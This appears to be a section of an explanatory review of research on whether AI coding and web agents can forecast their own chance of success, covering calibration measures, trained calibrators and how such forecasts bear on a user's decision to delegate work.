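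The researchers think a plausible-looking patch may distract the reviewer from how hard the task is. For example, one task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name of an option it needed. After the work, the reviewing agent found the patch's logic sound and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

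The agents' estimates of their chance of success fell during the work in 71% of runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and 97% of runs with Claude Opus 4.5, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Claude's average estimate went from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%. The drop was slightly larger in the runs that succeeded. A user who stopped the agent whenever its estimate fell would therefore stop some runs that would have succeeded.

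The falling estimates reduced Claude's ECE to 0.19 halfway through, lower than the 0.24 it reached after a search for bugs. But the average estimate started too high and ended too low, so it had to pass close to the true rate on the way. The AUC halfway through was only 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that confidence moved in the opposite direction. Ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 software tasks and estimated their chance of success after each tool use. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. The prompts may explain part of the difference, since Kaddour and colleagues asked the estimating agent to consider signs of confusion, which could invite doubt. Forecasts did not reliably improve in either study as agents got further into a task.

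### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

For every model, the instruction to look for bugs gave the lowest calibration error of the methods in the table. In one task, the patch added a single line to make a library website show a book's identifier. The ordinary review gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The review that looked for bugs gave it 25%, because another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and the patch did fail.

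A review that searches for bugs can reduce the calibration error (ECE) just by lowering every estimate. That seems to be what happened with GPT-5.2-Codex, whose estimates fell by 11 points for good patches and 12 for bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues got a much lower ECE, 0.01, by mathematically rescaling the ordinary estimates. Since those estimates had an AUC of only 0.58, users can't have learned much from the rescaled ones beyond the average success rate. With the other two models, the estimates fell further for bad patches than for good ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. This would be an improvement in discrimination, but it could be due to chance (p = .18 and .09). The search for bugs also cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

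Asking several models is not a safe alternative. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before starting work about whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. The quiz teams found agreement between agents more persuasive than anything else, so they would have done badly here.

### The user's choice

Suppose a programmer saves 60 minutes if an agent succeeds and loses 45 if it fails, because they have to find the fault and undo the changes. If p is the chance of success, the expected value of delegating the task is:

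60p − 45 × (1 − p) = 105p − 45 minutes

Delegating saves about 36 minutes on average if the chance of success is 77%, as forecast, but loses about 22 minutes at the true rate of 22%. The break-even point is 43%, so a programmer who believes the forecast will delegate at a loss. In practice the programmer would have to choose before the work starts, when the Gemini forecasts averaged 99%, which implies an average gain of 59 minutes. The early forecasts for the other two models also favour delegating, although it loses time at their true success rates.

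Correcting only the average forecast would lead the programmer to delegate nothing, which would prevent these losses but save no time. Delegating saves time only if the forecasts identify the tasks the agent is likely to solve. The table shows two imaginary forecasters for an agent that solves 27 of 100 tasks. Each marks 40 tasks as promising, and the programmer delegates only those.

| AUC of the forecasts | Successes among the 40 promising tasks | Time saved by delegating them |
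|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 16 (40%) | −120 minutes |
| 0.83 | 24 (60%) | +720 minutes |

The first forecaster is about as good as the best one in Kaddour and colleagues' study. It is better than guessing, but even the tasks it rates as promising fall below the break-even point.

A forecast made after the work can help the programmer decide whether to check the patch. If a ten-minute test always exposed a bad patch and avoided the 45-minute loss, delegating with a test would be worth 60p − 10 minutes. At a 22% chance of success, that is about +3 minutes, compared with −22 without the test. Testing is better than accepting the patch unchecked whenever the chance of success is below 78%. An inflated forecast is therefore harmful at this stage too, because people who rely on it skip a test they need.

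Barkan and colleagues gave language models a similar choice. Each model was offered nine programming contracts, one at a time, that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and it learned the outcome of those it accepted. It had a 50% chance of being able to do each job, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. Some models learned to be more selective. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose, although it did not get better at telling which jobs it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit.

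### Newer models are better calibrated

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 tasks that required web browsing and work with files, and 26 that simulated airline customer service, rating their confidence after each task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved in customer service, but not on the web and file tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

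Some models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) tested models' forecasts of their success on two sets of command-line tasks, made before they attempted the tasks. Every model was too optimistic on both sets. On the easier set, the average forecast exceeded the true success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

Faulty tests can make agents look more overconfident than they are. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, 24 of which contained errors, such as a wrong answer key. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, measured calibration improved. Coding benchmarks have the same problem if their tests reject working patches.

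### A calibrator that learns from past runs

Zhang, Xiong and Wu's remedy does not ask the agent for its confidence. It uses the probabilities that the model gave to the words it wrote throughout the run, and summarizes them in 48 numbers. These describe how the probabilities changed from step to step, how much they varied within a step, what they were at the first and last steps, and how long the run was. A simple formula then turns the numbers into a confidence:

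confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b))

Here x₁ to x₄₈ are the numbers, and the weights w and the constant b are fitted to past runs with known outcomes. A sum of 0.4 in the exponent gives a confidence of 60%, and a sum of −1 gives 27%. Because there are so few weights, a few hundred runs are enough to fit them. One version of the calibrator also drops the numbers that contribute little. The table compares it with the percentages the agents stated themselves.

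| Test | ECE, stated → calibrator | AUC, stated → calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 → 0.068 | 0.655 → 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 → 0.102 | 0.593 → 0.706 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.656 → 0.031 | 0.614 → 0.644 |

On the hardest test, the calibration error fell almost to zero, but discrimination between successes and failures barely improved. The calibrator must have learned mostly the agent's low success rate.

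That kind of knowledge doesn't carry over to other tasks. When Zhang and colleagues trained a calibrator on another set of exam questions and applied it to HLE, its AUC was 0.645, as good as the calibrator trained on HLE. But its ECE was 0.504, because it still predicted a much higher success rate than the agent achieved. A company that moves an agent to harder work would need to recalibrate its confidence estimates, even if the ranking of runs stayed useful.

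A calibrator trained on seven sets of questions was tested on an eighth, the web and file tasks that Rabanser and colleagues also used. It had a better ECE than a calibrator trained on those tasks (0.118 against 0.142) but a worse AUC (0.647 against 0.686).

Most of these tests require a single final answer, so they show little about long coding tasks. The method also needs access to word probabilities, which limited the models that Zhang and colleagues could test. Their calibrator scored completed runs, so it can help a user decide whether to check a result, but not whether to delegate the task.

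### Training a forecast at every step

Hathidara's remedy trains the agent to state a better percentage as it works. If Y is 1 when the attempt succeeds and 0 when it fails, and hₜ is everything the agent has seen and done up to step t, its stated confidence cₜ should match:

cₜ ≈ P(Y = 1 | hₜ)

The agent attempts each task several times. When an attempt ends, every step in it gets the same label Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each step then earns a reward based on the Brier score, 1 − (cₜ − Y)², where cₜ is the probability of success the agent stated at that step. If the agent states 80%, then 60%, then 20%, and the attempt fails, the three steps earn 0.36, 0.64 and 0.96. If it succeeds, they earn 0.96, 0.84 and 0.36. As with single answers, the agent earns the most on average by stating the true chance of success.

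Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in a text-based game about household chores. The model solved about 20% of the tasks both before and after training. Training with four versions of the reward cut calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this reduction came from lower average confidence, which fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, below the model's success rate. Confidence also became better at separating successful from failed attempts, with AUC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% belonged to successful attempts before training and 56% to 66% did afterwards.

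An agent can get a higher AUC by recognizing which tasks are too hard for it or by recognizing which of several attempts at the same task is going wrong. Hathidara measured these separately and found that the gain came from recognizing hard tasks. When the agent had both succeeded and failed at a task, its confidence distinguished the successful attempts from the failed ones no better than before. In a second text game, this improved somewhat in the first few steps, but the improvement faded over the rest of the attempt.

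An agent that predicts whether it will finish a task would be more useful for choosing tasks than for deciding when to abandon an attempt and start again. Even for choosing tasks, the main benefit of training was that the agent's confidence became informative sooner. If users had delegated only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, the untrained agent would have had a success rate of 36%, about the same as the trained agent. But the untrained agent's confidence was uninformative until it had received some feedback from the game. In a check of 64 tasks, it stated exactly 50% at the first step every time, whereas the trained agent's confidence at that step ranked tasks better than chance.

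High confidence scores can also simply reflect how long an attempt has run. In recordings of earlier attempts, a formula based only on the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted success better than the trained confidence in two of three environments. A long-running attempt is probably failing, which a user can see without a confidence score.

### What users do with a forecast

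At least one product has shown such forecasts to its users. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) introduced a green, yellow or red rating for Devin, the company's coding agent, at the start of a session and again after it had made a plan. When the rating was not green, Devin asked clarifying questions. It could also rate a list of tasks before starting any, so that users could assign it only the most promising ones. Cognition's documentation also gives a simpler rule of thumb, that Devin can probably do a task that would take the user three hours or less.

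Cognition says that users were twice as likely to accept the agent's code into the project after a green rating as after a red one. It published no data with this claim, and a programmer can't decide which tasks to delegate from the ratio alone. If the acceptance rates were 80% and 40%, the programmer in the example above would gain 39 minutes by delegating a green task and lose 3 by delegating a red one. If they were 20% and 10%, delegating either task would lose time. Seeing a green rating may also have made users more willing to accept the code.

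A search found no studies in which people saw an agent's forecast for a long task and then chose whether to delegate it or check the result, so the benefit to users is untested. Two recent studies looked at delegation without such forecasts. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students gave five everyday tasks to an AI agent. They trusted it least with sending an email (3.1 out of 5) and strongly wanted to approve that action first (4.65 out of 5). Another task had higher stakes, but the email could not be undone and other people would see it. A forecast of success doesn't show whether a failure could be reversed, so users might reasonably want to approve an email even when the forecast is 95%.

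*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people delegated more when they believed the AI was more accurate. With experience, they changed this belief in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. At that rate, someone who at first believes a forecast of 77%, and should lower their estimate to 30% after experience with the agent, would lower it only to about 54%. That is above the programmer's break-even point of 43%, so they would keep delegating at a loss.
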